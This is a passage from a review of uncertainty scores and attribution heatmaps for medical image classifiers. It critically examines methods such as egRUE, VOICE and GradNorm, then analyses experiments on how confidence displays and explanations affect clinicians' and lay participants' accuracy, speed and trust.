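A confidence score already helps to separate right answers from wrong ones, so an explanation can help to catch errors only if it contains information that the score lacks. The location of a heatmap's highlights often provides no such information. Chapagai and colleagues found that attribution was about equally concentrated on the chest for correct flags and false alarms. A number calculated from an explanation might still reveal a difference that isn't visible in the heatmap, but it might also just repeat the confidence score in another form. The entropy of the network's own probabilities is the natural baseline for comparison because it takes almost no computation.

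### Measuring error detection

The usual measure of error detection is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen wrong prediction has a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen correct one. Random uncertainty scores would give an AUROC of about 0.5.

In selective prediction, the classifier answers only the cases it is most certain about and passes the rest to a doctor. Coverage is the share of cases it answers, and risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. A risk-coverage curve plots one against the other, and the area under it (AURC) is the average risk over all levels of coverage. Suppose a classifier makes ten predictions, two of them wrong, and two uncertainty scores rank them from most to least certain:

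| Answers kept | Risk if the errors rank 6th and 10th | Risk if the errors rank 2nd and 10th |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.20 |
| 6 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| 9 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| 10 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| AURC, averaged over all ten levels | 0.075 | 0.203 |
| AUROC | 0.81 | 0.56 |

The best possible AURC here is 0.031, and a random ranking averages 0.2. The score that ranks an error second is therefore no better than random on AURC, although its AUROC is above 0.5. This is because a confident mistake stays among the kept answers at nearly every level of coverage. The AURC also falls when the classifier makes fewer errors, so it isn't a fair way to compare uncertainty methods that use different networks.

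Instead of testing whether a method detects wrong predictions, researchers often test out-of-distribution detection, using the AUROC for telling unfamiliar images from familiar ones. The two tasks differ because a network can classify an unfamiliar image correctly and a familiar one wrongly.

### Checking whether the answer holds

*Attribution-Based Confidence Metric For Deep Neural Networks* (Jha, Raj and colleagues, 2019) presents an early method. It changes parts of the image at random, choosing those with high attributions more often, and measures confidence as the share of altered images that keep the original label. Sampling by attribution saves computation because most random changes alter pixels that barely influence the prediction.

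Suppose the first toy member subtracts 1.5 from its logit and reports disease if the result is positive. With all three patches at 1, the result is 1.5. Given attributions of 2, 1 and 0, the chance of being blacked out is two thirds for A, one third for B and zero for C. The answer changes only when A is blacked out, so it holds in one third of the samples. It would hold in two thirds if every patch had a one-third chance. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) describes the attribution-based figure as a conservative estimate if the attributions are accurate. If A were saturated and had a gradient of zero, a gradient-based method would never black it out, and the confidence could be far too high. The method also misses stable mistakes, such as a confident diagnosis based on a ruler.

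Wu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Better Verified Explanations with Applications to Incorrectness and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, use proof rather than sampling to find a set of pixels *A* such that no change of up to ε to the remaining pixels can alter the predicted category. No pixel can be dropped from *A* without losing this guarantee. They report that the size of *A* is useful for detecting both wrong predictions and unfamiliar images.

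In the toy model with 1.5 subtracted, changing every patch by 0.2 lowers the logit by at most 0.6, so the answer holds without fixing any patch. If the model subtracts 2.5 instead, the logit is only 0.5 and the explanation has to include A or B. The explanation grows as the logit gets closer to the threshold, and the confidence score also measures that distance. In a deep network, a prediction can have both high confidence and a large explanation, because a confident prediction may still be easy to change.

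### Gradient norms and contrastive explanations

GradNorm, from Huang, Geng and Li (2021), in *On the Importance of Gradients for Detecting Distributional Shifts in the Wild*, measures the size of a gradient with respect to the network's weights instead of the pixels. It starts from the divergence between the softmax probabilities and an even split over all *K* categories. For the last layer, the gradient for the weight that connects feature *h*ⱼ to category *k* is

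(*p*ₖ − 1/*K*) · *h*ⱼ.

The gradient is large when the probabilities are far from even and the features are strong. Of these, only feature strength adds information to the confidence score. Huang and colleagues found that gradients were larger for familiar images. At a threshold that accepts 95% of familiar images, their method reduced the share of unfamiliar images mistaken for familiar ones by up to 16.33% compared with the best earlier method. This is evidence about detecting unfamiliar images, not wrong predictions, and the method doesn't produce a heatmap.

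*VOICE* (Prabhushankar and AlRegib, 2024), short for variance of induced contrastive explanations, starts from heatmaps. An ordinary heatmap shows why the network chose category *P*, while a contrastive one shows why it chose *P* rather than *Q*. *VOICE* computes a contrastive map for every *Q* whose probability exceeds 0.00001, by backpropagating a loss between *P* and *Q* instead of the logit. The variance of these maps at each pixel forms an uncertainty map. If this map overlaps heavily with the ordinary heatmap, the network is uncertain about the same region that supports its answer. *VOICE* measures this overlap with the intersection over union, which is the number of pixels marked in both maps divided by the number marked in either.

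On 500 ImageNet photographs, the average overlap was higher for wrong predictions in 22 of 24 combinations of network and heatmap method. For Grad-CAM on the VGG-16 network, it was 0.52 for wrong predictions and 0.39 for correct ones. Both exceptions came from Swin, a transformer. Prabhushankar and AlRegib attribute the exception for Grad-CAM++, a variant of Grad-CAM, to its coarse 7-by-7 grid, and the exception disappeared when they counted only brighter pixels. A coarse grid can't explain the other exception, guided backpropagation, because that method scores individual pixels.

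A difference between averages doesn't show how well the overlap identifies individual errors, or whether it does so better than confidence. The number of contrastive maps also depends directly on the softmax probabilities, because a less confident network usually has more categories above the threshold. VOICE may therefore largely be measuring confidence indirectly. Its scores followed the log-likelihood, which is based on the probability of the correct category, under blur and reduced contrast, but less closely under JPEG compression.

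### How egRUE works

The Expected Gradients Reconstruction Uncertainty Estimate, or egRUE, from Wang, Duell and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI*, combines attributions with a separate source of information. It builds on the Reconstruction Uncertainty Estimate (RUE), which treats an image as uncertain if a decoder can't redraw it from the classifier's features. The calculation has five steps:

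1. Train the classifier as usual. Its early layers, the encoder, turn an image into a list of features, and the remaining layers turn the features into a prediction.
2. Keep the encoder fixed and train a decoder to redraw the training images from their features. As *Towards Trustworthy Vital Sign Forecasting* (2025) explains, training the decoder afterwards avoids harming the classifier.
3. Redraw the new image and record the error at each pixel, εⱼ = |*x*ⱼ − *x̂*ⱼ|.
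4. Compute each pixel's attribution φⱼ with expected gradients, a relative of Integrated Gradients that uses many training images as baselines. Convert the attributions into weights that add up to 1: ωⱼ = |φⱼ| / Σᵢ |φᵢ|.
5. Multiply each error by its weight and add up the results: egRUE = Σⱼ ωⱼεⱼ.

The products ωⱼεⱼ form an uncertainty map. RUE simply adds up the errors without weights.

For the first toy member, suppose the training images have an average intensity of 0.5 in every patch. With all three patches at 1, the attributions are 1, 0.5 and 0, so the weights are 2/3, 1/3 and 0. If the decoder redraws the patches as 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, the errors are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. RUE is 1.0, and most of it comes from C, which the model does not use. egRUE is 0.067 + 0.1 + 0, or 0.167, and its map peaks at B.

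Wang and colleagues also prove that the prediction error lies between two constant multiples of the uncertainty estimate. The proof assumes invertible linear layers, but an image classifier has non-linear layers and discards most of the image by design. For egRUE, the upper limit also involves dividing by the smallest weight, which is zero if the model ignores even one pixel. The proof therefore gives no useful limit on the error for a real image.

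### Results on retinal scans and blood cells

Wang and colleagues tested egRUE on OCTMNIST, which contains retinal scans in four categories, and BloodMNIST, which contains microscope images of eight types of blood cell. To make the tests harder, they added 618 retinal scans from OCTDL to the 1,000 OCTMNIST test scans, and 3,421 blood cell images from Raabin to the 3,421 BloodMNIST test images.

On OCTMNIST, egRUE had the highest AUROC for detecting errors, 0.786, followed by a deep ensemble with 0.757. A Bayesian network scored 0.701, dropout 0.665, an evidential network 0.624, and a posterior network 0.644 or 0.579, depending on whether its aleatoric or epistemic score was used. On BloodMNIST, egRUE again did best, with 0.930. The table shows the AURC on BloodMNIST and the AUROC for distinguishing OCTMNIST scans from three kinds of unfamiliar image:

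| Method | BloodMNIST AURC (lower is better) | Same diseases, from OCTDL | Other diseases, from OCTDL | Chest X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| egRUE | 0.139 | 0.961 | 0.977 | 1.000 |
| Entropy | 0.306 | 0.674 | 0.386 | 0.826 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.307 | 0.661 | 0.392 | 0.844 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.204 | 0.739 | 0.497 | 0.900 |
| Posterior network, aleatoric | 0.202 | 0.625 | 0.492 | 0.500 |
| Posterior network, epistemic | 0.205 | 0.565 | 0.483 | 0.470 |
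| Bayesian network | 0.165 | 0.742 | 0.734 | 0.896 |
| Evidential network | 0.223 | 0.633 | 0.669 | 0.760 |

egRUE is clearly the best of these methods at recognising unfamiliar scans. It takes about 0.002 seconds per image, compared with 0.0013 for entropy and 0.010 for the ensemble.

The error detection results are harder to interpret because of the added images. egRUE distinguished Raabin images from BloodMNIST images almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.997. If the classifier were right about 95% of the original images but only 30% of the added ones, a score that only identified each image's source, without error, would detect wrong predictions with an AUROC of 0.85. Much of egRUE's 0.930 may therefore come from recognising the other laboratory's images. This ability is useful when a hospital buys a new microscope, but it doesn't show that egRUE can find mistakes among familiar images.

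Comparisons with deep ensembles also make the gains look larger than they are. Wang and colleagues report improvements of 151% to 330% in the correlation between uncertainty and prediction error. The 330% comes from a tabular health dataset for predicting colorectal cancer, where the ensemble's correlation was −0.262. Plain entropy reached 0.703 on that dataset, higher than egRUE's 0.602. Entropy has an advantage on this measure because the prediction error is cross-entropy, which is computed from the same probabilities. But entropy also matched egRUE's AUROC of 0.812 and nearly matched its AURC (0.045 against 0.044). On similar data for lung cancer, egRUE was slightly ahead, with an AUROC of 0.835 against 0.814.

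The quoted gains of 11% to 97% in recognising unfamiliar images also exclude the closest result. On images of bone marrow cells, egRUE scored 0.946 and the ensemble 0.943.

### Is an image that is hard to redraw also hard to classify?

RUE and egRUE assume that a decoder trained on the same images as the classifier will fail on the same kinds of image. *Can input reconstruction be used to directly estimate uncertainty of a regression U-Net model?* (2023) supports this for networks that predict radiation doses from CT scans of people with head and neck cancer. In that study, the error in reconstructing the scan correlated better with the error in the predicted dose than uncertainty estimates from an ensemble or dropout did.

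However, some details are hard to reconstruct only because the classifier doesn't need them and so doesn't retain them. *Robust Uncertainty Estimation under Distribution Shift via Difference Reconstruction* (Xu, Wang and Fan, 2026) describes the reconstruction error as a sum of real uncertainty and lost information. In photographs of the retina, the error often highlights blood vessels, although the signs of glaucoma lie mainly in the optic disc and the cup at its centre. egRUE's weights should reduce this problem if the classifier ignores the vessels and the attributions are faithful.

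Xu and colleagues instead attach two decoders at different depths of the network and measure the difference between their reconstructions, so that details missing from both cancel out. This difference detected retinal photographs from an unfamiliar collection with an AUROC of 0.87. Comparing a single decoder's reconstruction with the original photograph scored 0.86, so the missing vessels apparently made little difference to detection. Entropy scored only 0.38, which means the network tended to be more certain about the unfamiliar photographs than the familiar ones.

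The assumption fails more seriously for ambiguous images. A blurred X-ray has little fine detail, so a decoder may reconstruct it more accurately than a sharp X-ray, even though the diagnosis is harder. A skin lesion halfway between benign and malignant can also look much like the training images. In both cases the network's probabilities may be close to 50%, in which case entropy would flag the image when the reconstruction error does not. Weighting each pixel's error by its attribution doesn't help if the error is small everywhere.

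### How much the attributions contribute

Comparing egRUE with RUE shows what the weights add, since both use the same reconstruction errors:

| Dataset | AURC for RUE | AURC for egRUE |
|---|---|---|
| Lung cancer | 0.021 | 0.015 |
| Colorectal cancer | 0.049 | 0.044 |
| OCTMNIST | 0.129 | 0.120 |
| BloodMNIST | 0.142 | 0.139 |

The weights helped on all four datasets, so they probably have some effect. But the improvements on the image datasets were smaller than the standard deviation between training runs, which was at least 0.013. On BloodMNIST, the AURC was 0.306 for entropy, 0.142 for RUE and 0.139 for egRUE, so nearly all of the improvement over entropy came from the decoder.

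Attributions therefore seem to add little to error detection, while reconstruction adds a lot when some images come from a new source. The weights may still be useful for the uncertainty map, which Wang and colleagues also showed to medical experts. It remains to be tested whether combining egRUE with entropy finds more errors among familiar images than entropy alone.

Some baselines that use only a network's probabilities are stronger than entropy. *A Data-Driven Measure of Relative Uncertainty for Misclassification Detection* (2023) learns which patterns of softmax probabilities tend to accompany mistakes. For an ensemble or dropout, Toure and Stephens's per-category measure of disagreement is another strong baseline that needs no attributions. It improved on mutual information for diabetic retinopathy, and compared with variance, it lowered the risk by 56.2% among the answers kept.

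## Experiments with clinicians shown confidence and heatmaps

In a hospital, a doctor usually makes the final diagnosis, so a confidence score or heatmap can help patients only by changing what the doctor does. Researchers have measured clinicians' accuracy and speed with these aids, how much they say they trust the classifier, and which displays they prefer. A good result on one measure doesn't imply a good result on the others.

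### Accuracy and speed

Djoumessi and colleagues asked six ophthalmologists to look for diabetic retinopathy in photographs of the retina, with and without help from their sparse BagNet, a network that computes its own evidence map. In the first task, the ophthalmologists worked unaided. In the second, they saw the network's prediction and its confidence. In the third, they also saw up to 12 boxes around the patches with the strongest evidence. Each task had 60 photographs, 20 each of healthy eyes, mild disease and moderate disease. The researchers chose them so that the network misclassified a quarter of each group.

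| | Unaided | Prediction and confidence | Boxes added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, all photographs | 61.1% | 75.8% | 78.6% |
| Accuracy, healthy eyes | 56.7% | 84.2% | 81.7% |
| Accuracy, mild disease | 48.3% | 61.7% | 73.3% |
| Seconds per photograph, all | 15.2 | 15.9 | 11.7 |
| Seconds per photograph, mild disease | 15.2 | 17.5 | 12.1 |

Neither kind of help had a significant effect on accuracy for moderate disease. Across all the photographs, most of the gain came from the prediction and confidence. The boxes added 2.8 percentage points, or about ten more correct answers out of 360, which could easily be due to chance. An ophthalmologist who accepted every prediction would have scored 75%.

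Boxes seemed to help most with mild disease, where accuracy rose by nearly 12 points. Djoumessi and colleagues conclude that explanations are most effective for difficult decisions. However, they base this conclusion on a significant difference between using the boxes and having no help. The difference between using the boxes and seeing only the prediction and confidence was not significant (*p* = 0.13).

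The evidence on speed is stronger. Adding the boxes cut the time per photograph by about a quarter, probably because they showed the ophthalmologists where to point the on-screen magnifier. Djoumessi and colleagues don't report varying the order of the tasks, so practice may explain part of the reduction. But the ophthalmologists were no faster in the second task than in the first, so practice is less likely to explain all of it.

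Three of the six ophthalmologists were authors of the study and had also marked the lesions used to check the network's boxes. The published confidence intervals treat the 360 answers in each task as independent, although they came from only six people, so the intervals understate how much the results might differ with six other ophthalmologists.

*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda, Hauser and colleagues, 2024) reports a much larger experiment with 116 clinicians, nearly all of them dermatologists. Each clinician classified the same 15 images of skin lesions as melanoma or nevus (a harmless mole) three times, with at least two weeks between rounds. They worked unaided in the first round and saw the classifier's diagnosis in the second. In the third they also saw an explanation, which named features such as grey patterns, outlined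 the area with the highest Grad-CAM scores for each feature and described the evidence as strong or weak. The researchers used outlines because the dermatologists they consulted complained that a coloured heatmap hid the lesion.

The average of the clinicians' accuracy on melanomas and on nevi was 66.2% unaided, 72.3% with the classifier's diagnosis and 73.2% with the explanation as well. Only the first increase was significant. With the explanation, 52 clinicians did better than with the diagnosis alone, 34 did worse and 30 did the same. Clinicians with more experience of examining skin lesions under magnification gained slightly more, with a correlation of 0.2. The classifier scored 81% on the full set of test images, so most participants would probably have done better by accepting all its diagnoses.

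In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of showing clinicians a heatmap before the network's diagnosis. The participants, 54 student radiographers and 40 qualified ones, looked for abnormalities in X-rays of the arm and hand. Each received three examinations at random from a set of 21. They judged the images unaided, then with a heatmap, and finally with the network's diagnosis and a percentage confidence. The network had done well on its original test images but was right about only 12 of these 21 examinations.

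Accuracy was 52.2% unaided, 52.8% with the heatmap and 60.6% after participants saw the diagnosis. In examinations with an abnormality, the heatmap significantly lowered accuracy from 65.9% to 57.6%, and the diagnosis then raised it to 72.4%. The heatmap is hard to use before the diagnosis is shown because participants don't know which answer it explains.

The final increase is also hard to interpret. Participants judged each image separately before and after the heatmap, but they judged the whole examination after the diagnosis, when they had seen all the views again. A fracture that is invisible from the front may be obvious from the side, so the extra views could account for part of the gain. Viewing conditions were poor, since forty participants used a mobile phone and only three used a diagnostic display.

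### When the classifier is wrong

Average accuracy can hide over-reliance, so researchers also have to look separately at the cases in which the classifier is wrong.

Djoumessi and colleagues found that neither kind of help significantly changed the ophthalmologists' accuracy on photographs that the BagNet misclassified. They contrast this with earlier studies in which wrong advice did harm. But each task included only 90 answers to such photographs, too few to rule out moderate harm. The ophthalmologists decided faster with the boxes than with only the prediction and confidence, even when the network was wrong.

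Djoumessi and colleagues report that adding the boxes improved accuracy on the photographs that the network got right (*p* < 0.0001). Such a small p-value is hard to reconcile with a gain of about ten correct answers overall and no detectable change on the other photographs.

The dermatologists agreed with the classifier slightly more often after they saw explanations, with agreement rising from 77.1% to 79.5% of cases. When the classifier was wrong, agreement rose from 63.0% to 67.9%, but this increase wasn't statistically significant (confidence interval −1.2 to 10.9 percentage points). The explanations may therefore have increased reliance on the classifier whether it was right or wrong.

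The harm from wrong advice was clearer among the radiographers. When the network was wrong, their accuracy fell from 62.3% unaided to 58.8% with the heatmap and 57.5% after they saw the network's diagnosis. Students lost 9.6 points in all and qualified radiographers lost 4.3. The confidence figures could be badly misleading. The network was 99.3% confident in the wrong answer for one examination and 83.6% confident in the right answer for another.

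An experiment with 220 physicians in the United States, 132 of them radiologists, compared two kinds of explanation for diagnostic advice on chest X-rays. Some physicians saw boxes around the regions that supported a diagnosis, while others saw a typical X-ray of the suggested disease to compare with the patient's. Each physician read eight X-rays, six with correct advice and two with incorrect, and all the advice came with a confidence score between 65% and 94%. Radiologists prepared the advice and explanations in advance, without using a real classifier.

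| | Boxes | Example X-ray |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with correct advice | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| Accuracy with incorrect advice | 23.6% | 26.1% |
| Seconds spent on correct advice | 19.0 | 22.7 |
| Seconds spent on incorrect advice | 19.6 | 23.5 |

Physicians were significantly more accurate with boxes when the advice was correct. They were slightly less accurate with boxes when it was incorrect, but this difference could be due to chance, partly because each physician saw only two such cases. However, physicians also agreed with the advice more quickly when it came with boxes, whether it was right or wrong. Boxes thus reduced under-reliance and may have increased over-reliance.

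The confidence score changed the effect of the boxes. When the advice was correct, non-radiologist physicians did better with boxes than with an example only if the stated confidence was high, while radiologists did so only if it was low. The design limits what this tells us. The experimenters chose the scores at random, so a physician who followed the advice only at high confidence would not have avoided more errors. They also drew tighter boxes for high-confidence advice, so the tightness of the boxes, as well as the score, could have influenced the physicians.

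*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) reports a randomised trial of whether heatmaps help clinicians when a model relies on something irrelevant. The researchers gave 457 clinicians descriptions and chest X-rays of patients with acute respiratory failure. Everyone saw some cases with a model's scores for three possible causes, but only one randomly chosen group also saw heatmaps. In some of these cases the model was deliberately biased. For example, one version reported pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over, and its heatmaps marked parts of the X-ray unrelated to pneumonia.

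The clinicians were right 73.0% of the time without a model. An ordinary model raised their accuracy by 2.9 points without heatmaps and 4.4 points with them. The biased models lowered it by 11.3 points without heatmaps and 9.1 points with them. That difference of about two points was not significant, so the heatmaps did little to protect clinicians from the bias they were supposed to expose. This experiment is stronger evidence than an example in which a researcher who already knows about the ruler notices it on a heatmap.

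Wang and colleagues, who developed egRUE, tested a map of the uncertainty instead. Five medical experts looked at nine images of blood cells, together with a network's predictions and uncertainty scores. The network was right and certain about three images, wrong and uncertain about three, and wrong but certain about three. The experts agreed with the wrong predictions in 12 of 30 responses.

Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that uncertainty scores alone don't prevent over-reliance. But half of the wrong predictions had low uncertainty scores, which would encourage even a careful expert to agree with them. Nobody judged the images without seeing the scores, so the scores may still have prevented some mistakes.

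The experts then saw the uncertainty maps and reported whether their confidence in the prediction had changed. Confidence tended to rise for correct predictions and fall for wrong ones with high uncertainty. The effect was mixed for wrong predictions with low uncertainty. In four responses to these predictions, an expert became more confident in the wrong answer, each time because the map matched what the expert was already unsure about. A plausible uncertainty map can apparently make a wrong prediction more convincing. The experts didn't classify the images again, so we don't know how many of the 12 mistakes the maps would have corrected.

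### Felt trust and confidence

Chanda and colleagues also asked the dermatologists to rate their trust in each of the classifier's decisions from 1 to 10. With explanations, the average trust rating rose from about 6.7 to 6.95, which is less than 4%, and the dermatologists' average rating of confidence in their own diagnoses rose by a similar amount. Both increases were statistically significant, but they were smaller than the paper's reported figures of 17.5% for trust and 12.3% for confidence suggest.

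The reported percentages are apparently averages of each image's relative change, which gives extra weight to increases from low ratings. For example, if one trust rating rises from 2 to 4 and another falls from 4 to 2, the changes are +100% and −50%. They average +25%, although average trust has not changed.

In the round with explanations, the dermatologists' trust averaged 6.95 when the classifier was confident and 6.96 when it wasn't. Trust had also been almost the same in the previous round (6.74 and 6.67), when they saw no information about confidence. If they had used this information once they had it, they should have trusted the uncertain predictions less. But they had to infer the classifier's confidence in a diagnosis from the words "strong" or "weak" beside individual features, and may not have noticed it. A percentage beside the diagnosis might have had more effect, but the experiment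 didn't test this.

Trust depended far more on whether the dermatologists agreed with the classifier's diagnosis, averaging 7.55 when they did and 4.8 when they didn't. When both diagnosed melanoma, trust was also somewhat higher if the classifier named the same features as the dermatologists (correlation 0.23). For nevi, the correlation was slightly negative. The dermatologists therefore seem to have based their trust partly on plausibility, at least for melanoma.

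The radiographers' trust fell during the experiment, from 4.1 to 3.4 among students and from 3.9 to 3.2 among qualified radiographers, on a scale from 0 to 5. Sixteen of the 94 participants gave no final rating, which may have affected the averages. Lower trust seems sensible given that the network was right about only 57% of the examinations, but an experimenter aiming to raise trust would have counted it as a failure.

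Self-reports can also miss effects on behaviour. The ophthalmologists became more accurate and then faster, but their confidence in their own answers did not change significantly. They rated it 3.8 out of 5 unaided, 3.7 with the prediction and 3.6 with the boxes. Among the 220 physicians, the type of explanation changed accuracy and speed but had no significant effect on how confident they felt or how useful they found the advice.

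### What clinicians prefer

In *Exploring clinician interpretability of AI decision support systems for surgical anatomy recognition*, Khan, Adams and colleagues (2026) asked 47 neurosurgeons to rate five displays. The surgeons saw a single still image from an operation on the pituitary gland, on which a program had outlined nearby structures such as arteries. A certainty map coloured each area by how sure the program was of its outline, and a certainty score gave one percentage per structure. The third was a saliency map. One of the other two gave a score for the scene's similarity to the training images, and the other showed the two most similar training images.

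| Display | Average satisfaction | "Shows how accurate the AI is" | "Helps me understand how the AI works" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty map | 4.18 | 4.32 | 4.00 |
| Certainty score | 4.08 | 4.38 | 3.85 |
| Similarity score | 3.80 | 4.11 | 3.70 |
| Most similar images | 3.68 | 3.64 | 3.83 |
| Saliency map | 3.62 | 3.53 | 3.62 |

The saliency map came last even for understanding how the AI works, which is its main purpose. The surgeons did not rank it significantly higher than the outlines with no extra information. One surgeon objected that "you know it is looking there but not whether it's confident about its predictions". Others complained that it marked the most obvious structures but not the boundaries between them, where a mistake is most dangerous.

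Some surgeons found the certainty map too cluttered to use during an operation. One asked whether a certainty score of 75% was high enough to drill next to the carotid artery, and another expected to judge a score of 80% by whether the other scores on the screen were higher or lower.

The surgeons were giving opinions about a mock-up, and a surgeon could prefer a display that made her decisions worse. Khan and colleagues coloured the maps by hand and made up the percentages, so the surgeons never saw a certainty map that was wrong. The program also outlined structures instead of assigning the image to a category, and a certainty map suits that task more naturally than it suits classifying an image as pneumonia. Khan and colleagues mention follow-up simulations suggesting that certainty estimates may improve surgeons' trust calibration and performance.

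*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap between opinions and decisions in a review of 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations. The search for studies ended in November 2025. The review concludes that attribution methods, which include heatmaps, are more often associated with better perceptions of a system, while their effect on decisions is less clear. In several studies, explanations that used similar examples or named medical concepts were associated with improvements in both perceptions and decisions.

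These experiments support the first conclusion better than the second. When the advice was correct, the 220 physicians did better with boxes than with example X-rays, and the neurosurgeons ranked the most similar images last. The dermatologists saw named medical features as well as outlines, but their accuracy barely changed.

Ud Din and colleagues classify any study with fewer than ten clinicians as having a high risk of bias, whatever its design, so the experiments with six ophthalmologists and with five blood cell experts are both high risk. The rule is reasonable for judging whether a result applies to clinicians in general, though Ud Din and colleagues admit that their thresholds are somewhat arbitrary. It does not take each study's research question into account. The 47 neurosurgeons easily pass the threshold, but their ratings do not measure accuracy, whereas the six ophthalmologists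 at least diagnosed real photographs with and without the boxes.

### Isolating the effect of the combination

To find out whether confidence and heatmaps work better together than separately, an experiment needs four conditions. Clinicians see the prediction alone, the prediction with confidence, the prediction with a heatmap, or the prediction with both. The effect of combining them is the interaction:

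interaction = (both − heatmap only) − (confidence only − prediction alone).

Suppose doctors' accuracy is 70% with the prediction alone, 74% with confidence added, 73% with a heatmap added and 75% with both. Confidence adds 4 points without a heatmap but only 2 points with a heatmap, so the interaction is (75 − 73) − (74 − 70), or −2 points. Perhaps both aids help doctors to catch the same errors. A positive interaction would mean that each aid makes the other more useful.

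None of these experiments has all four conditions, so none can measure the interaction. Some can answer part of the question:

| Experiment | What the researchers varied | What the comparison can isolate |
|---|---|---|
| Djoumessi and colleagues | Added boxes to the prediction and confidence | The effect of boxes on people who already have the confidence score, if the order of the tasks didn't matter |
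| Jabbour and colleagues | Added heatmaps to the model's scores | The effect of heatmaps on people who already have the scores |
| Wang and colleagues | Added an uncertainty map to the uncertainty score | Self-reported changes in confidence only |
| Chanda and colleagues | Added the explanation and the worded confidence together | Their joint effect, if the order of the rounds didn't matter |
| Rainey and colleagues | Showed a heatmap, then a diagnosis with confidence | The effect of a heatmap without a diagnosis |
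| Khan and colleagues | Showed each display separately | Preferences between displays |

In the experiment with 220 physicians, everyone received both a confidence score and an explanation. The experiment can show how the type of explanation interacts with the level of confidence, but not whether physicians do better with either aid than without it.

The trial by Jabbour and colleagues gives the best estimate of what a heatmap adds to a score, because it randomly assigned many clinicians to the two groups. None of the experiments shows what confidence adds for someone who already has a diagnosis and a heatmap. Djoumessi and colleagues could have measured the interaction between confidence and boxes by adding two tasks, one with only the prediction and one with the prediction and boxes, and varying the order of the tasks.

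Six ophthalmologists would still have been far too few to reliably detect an interaction of two percentage points. With 360 independent answers in each condition and an accuracy of about 77%, the standard error of the interaction would be about 4.4 points. An 80% chance of detecting the effect would require roughly 14,000 answers per condition, although having the same clinicians judge the same images in every condition could reduce that number.

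## Experiments with non-experts, and how trust is measured

Experiments with non-experts usually involve online workers or students, who classify everyday photographs instead of X-rays. Researchers can recruit hundreds of participants, which makes it easier to compare several displays at once. Some experiments test whether a saliency map helps people understand a network, while others test whether it helps them use the network's advice.

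### Predicting a network's answers

Someone who understands a network should be able to predict what it will do with a new image. In *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020) tested this with 64 people who had a technical background. Participants predicted whether a CNN would report a cat in each of seven photographs and a horse in each of seven others. Before each prediction, they saw 12 similar photographs with the network's results, including some mistakes. Half the participants also saw heatmaps of these 12 examples, made with layer-wise relevance propagation, but nobody saw a heatmap of the new photograph.

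Participants predicted the network's output correctly 60.7% of the time with heatmaps and 55.1% without (*p* = 0.045). Even with heatmaps, they foresaw only 43.8% of the cases where the network missed an animal and 49.2% of those where it reported one that wasn't there. They tended to overestimate the network's accuracy. Across all groups, they predicted that it would be right 67.3% of the time, but it was right on only six of the 14 photographs.

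The network reported the animal in ten of the 14 photographs, six times correctly and four times wrongly. A participant who always answered "yes" would therefore have scored 71%, which is higher than even the 60.7%.

Unlike the clinical experiments, this one had all four combinations of heatmaps and scores. Half of each group also saw a bar chart of the network's ten highest classification scores for each example. The scores had no significant effect on participants' predictions, and there was no sign of an interaction with the heatmaps (*p* = 0.81). But with only about 16 people per combination, the experiment could have missed a moderate interaction. It tested how well people predicted the network, not whether they made better decisions with its help.

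The heatmaps did change what people noticed. Participants listed the features they thought the network used. Among those who saw heatmaps, 84% of the features listed were things a heatmap could mark, such as ears or legs, compared with 55% among those who didn't. But a heatmap can't mark poor contrast or lighting, which may also affect the result. And when the network fails to recognize a cat, the heatmap for "cat" usually highlights very little, so it doesn't show what was missing.

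*How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (Müller, 2024) reviewed 68 user studies of saliency maps, most of them with non-experts. Of the 47 that included a comparison without maps, 55% found a benefit, 70% found no effect and 30% found harm. The percentages add up to more than 100 because one study can report several results, and they don't show how large the effects were.

Saliency maps helped most consistently when people were looking for a bias or fault in the model. For example, people who saw maps were less likely to recommend a biased model for sale, although they did not reject it completely. When people classified the images themselves, maps usually helped only if the model was right. Several studies found that maps made people agree with the model more without making them more accurate. In one of these studies, maps made people more likely to accept unconfident predictions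 and less likely to accept confident ones.

### Advice with confidence and explanations

Chiaburu, Haußer and Bießmann (2024), in *Confident Teacher, Confident Student?*, asked 1,200 online workers to identify three easily confused species of wild bee. Each worker classified ten photographs alone, ten with a network's advice and ten alone again. The advice took six forms, each shown to 200 people, and none used saliency maps. Two kinds of explanation marked visual concepts, such as a fuzzy orange thorax, as relevant or irrelevant, and two showed similar training photographs.

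Advice made people more accurate, but adding explanations to the network's prediction did not noticeably help. People did best on photographs about which the network was certain, as we would expect if they simply copied its answers, because a network is usually right more often when it is certain. They were about as accurate on the last ten photographs as on the first ten, so the explanations apparently taught no lasting skill, though people may also have been tired by then.

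When the network was wrong, people agreed with it this often:

| Advice | Agreement with wrong predictions |
|---|---|
| Prediction only | 47.3% |
| Prediction and confidence | 52.3% |
| Concepts, two methods | 47.7% and 45.3% |
| Similar photographs, two methods | 63.0% and 69.1% |

Similar photographs may have made the network's mistakes more convincing because the network had put them in the same category. The rates come from the misclassified images in a pool of only 45, so a few unusual bees could have strongly affected them. Still, there is no evidence here that confidence scores protected people from the network's errors.

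Confidence was more useful in *Why not both?* (Papantonis and Belle, 2023), which asked 112 people to predict from eight facts, such as age, education and occupation, whether someone earned more than $100,000 a year. Participants answered alone, saw a model's advice and then answered again. One group saw only the prediction. A second also saw the model's confidence, a third also saw how reliable the model was for each of the two answers, and a fourth saw all of this plus charts of how much each fact had influenced the model.

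The model was right 75% of the time. Every group except the one shown only the prediction ended up significantly more accurate than the model, and adding charts did not improve accuracy further. Advice helped mainly when people were unsure and the model was confident. When both were confident, the group with charts became slightly less accurate after seeing the advice.

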